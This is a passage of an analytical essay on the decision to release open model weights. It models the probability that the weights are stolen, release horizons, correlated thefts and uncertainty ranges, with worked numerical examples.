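- AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months in hacking in mid-2026, down from six to ten months in most of 2025.
- Epoch AI put the gap in hacking at six to seven months in October 2026. Its earlier estimate for general capability was four months.
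- *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of eight to ten months on tests whose questions are private and four to six months on public ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, since developers can train on public questions.

These figures describe past releases. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. AISI also tested only hacking, so a developer worried about biological weapons would need a separate estimate. If American developers gained the lead of one to two years that Anthropic hopes for, the calculation should use a longer horizon, and theft would matter more.

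The horizon can also differ between actors. A state whose own companies keep their best models private may have an equally capable model before the public does. For that state, the horizon ends when its own developers catch up.

A developer can shorten the remaining horizon by delaying its release. The Chinese developer Z.AI let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights, according to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at the company. If harm builds up at a steady rate and the horizon is six months, a three-month delay roughly halves the harm that a release adds.

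Ending the horizon when somebody else would publish can understate the effect of a release. Suppose two developers have equally capable models, and each expects the other to publish within a week. Each can calculate that its own release adds only a week of public access, even though together the two releases give the public access to such a model months earlier. A government whose rules cover both developers should therefore treat their releases as one decision, and end the horizon when a developer outside its control would publish an equally capable model.

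### Which theft belongs in the formula

p should be the probability that, before the horizon ends, a named actor steals a model at least as capable as the one the developer might release. The actor matters because H(stolen) depends on who has the copy, so a forecast of "any theft" is too broad.

A company's p should include the chance that a state has already stolen an equally good model from another company. A state that has copied such a model from Anthropic, for example, would gain little from a release by OpenAI. Theft of a weaker model does not count, because a release would still give the state something better.

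Earlier thefts also count toward p. If a developer is about to publish a model that other companies matched privately three months ago, a state has already had three months to steal an equivalent. So p can be higher for a model somewhat behind the closed frontier than for the newest one.

A market price for an announced theft is the wrong input for p. Manifold's 41% covered any attacker and four companies' models, including old ones, which makes it too high. It also counted only thefts that were detected and disclosed, which biases it in the other direction, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

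Forecasts of actual theft also need adjusting. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that some state will steal frontier weights from some leading developer within four years. At a constant rate, the chance within half a year is 11%. If the state being assessed is responsible for 70% of such thefts, and half of the stolen models are good enough to count, p is only about 4%. The added harm then falls from 100 to 99.6, or from 10 to 9.6 if only that state's access matters.

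Dean's workshop poll is compatible with rates of 11% to 35% a year for theft by any state from any US company. Over six months, those rates give 6% to 19%, before any adjustment for the specific actor or model. People who expect a theft by 2030 should therefore still use a fairly low p for a release decision with a six-month horizon, unless they think the state already has access to the developer's systems or has stolen an equivalent model.

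### Using a range

Nobody can justify a precise value for p, but a range is easy to use. If the chance of theft in the original example is between 20% and 80%, the added harm is between 98 (at 20%) and 92 (at 80%). As long as the harms do not vary with p, the average added harm depends only on the average p, so a forecaster whose average is 50% can use 95.

Uncertainty about the harms usually matters more than uncertainty about the probability of theft, p. With p fixed at 50%, varying H(open) from 50 to 200 moves the added harm from 45 to 195, whereas varying p from 0 to 100% moves it only from 100 to 90. In that case, it would be far more useful to have better estimates of what criminals and other members of the public would do with a model than a better forecast of theft. The forecast becomes much more important if only the thief's access matters.

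*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to handle several uncertain inputs. For each input, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two. A computer then repeatedly draws a value for each input and calculates the result, which produces a distribution of results. Murray and colleagues use this method to estimate how much AI increases the harm attackers cause, compared with a baseline without AI. For a decision about whether to release a model's weights, the baseline would instead have to be a world where the weights stay closed but may be stolen.

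Each draw takes all its values from the same expert, so that it reflects one coherent view. This matters when inputs are correlated, as p and H(stolen) probably are, because states try harder to steal more dangerous models. Suppose a model is equally likely to be dangerous, with an 80% chance of theft and 18 units of harm if stolen, or mild, with a 20% chance and 2 units. Multiplying the averages, 50% and 10 units, suggests that theft reduces the added harm by 5 units. The correct reduction is the average of 0.8 × 18 and 0.2 × 2, which is 7.4 units.

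Averaging the theft intensity before calculating the chance of theft also gives the wrong answer over long horizons. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, which deals with rewards that may be lost before they arrive, recommends weighting the result for each possible rate by the probability of that rate. If λ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9 per year, the chance of theft within two years is 51%, but using the average intensity of 0.5 gives 63%. The expected time before the thief has the model, counting only those two years, is 1.37 years instead of 1.26. Over half a year the difference is negligible.

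### Several states and shared causes

Thefts by different states are probably linked, just as repeated attempts on one company are. Murray and colleagues handle such links by estimating the shared cause first. Suppose there is a 25% chance that a developer has a serious flaw. Each of two states has a 90% chance of stealing the model if the flaw exists and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Each state's overall chance is then 30%.

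| | At least one state steals it | Both states steal it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent 30% chances | 51% | 9% |
| Shared flaw | 39% | 21% |

If each state does 10 units of harm with its copy, whether or not the other state also has one, the expected harm is 6 units in both rows. The link then makes no difference, and one can add up the states' separate contributions.

The link between the thefts matters when their harms don't simply add up. If a second thief adds nothing to the original 10 units, the expected harm is 5.1 with independent chances and 3.9 with the shared flaw. If two states with the model do 30 units of harm between them, perhaps because they use it against each other, the expected harm is 6.9 with independent chances and 8.1 with the shared flaw. A forecaster should therefore decide how the harms combine before estimating how closely the thefts are linked.

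### When the decision changes the probability

Because p applies only if the developer keeps the weights private, it should reflect the security the developer would then provide. Brundage argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that companies could choose how much convenience to give up for each model, and protect the most sensitive weights far more strictly than the rest. If better protection cut the chance of theft from 50% to 20%, a release would add 8 units of harm from that state instead of 5.

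Publishing a model also gives states less reason to steal comparable models from other companies, though they may still want a better one. If every developer kept its models closed, theft attempts might become more frequent, so an estimate of p based on a period with many good open models could be too low for a world without them.

The number of attempts may also depend on security. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not capture how a higher chance of success could attract more attackers. If a state makes two independent attempts, each with a 20% chance of success, the chance of theft is 36%. Better security that halves the success rate lowers this to 19%. If the state also drops one attempt because its prospects are worse, the chance falls to 10%.
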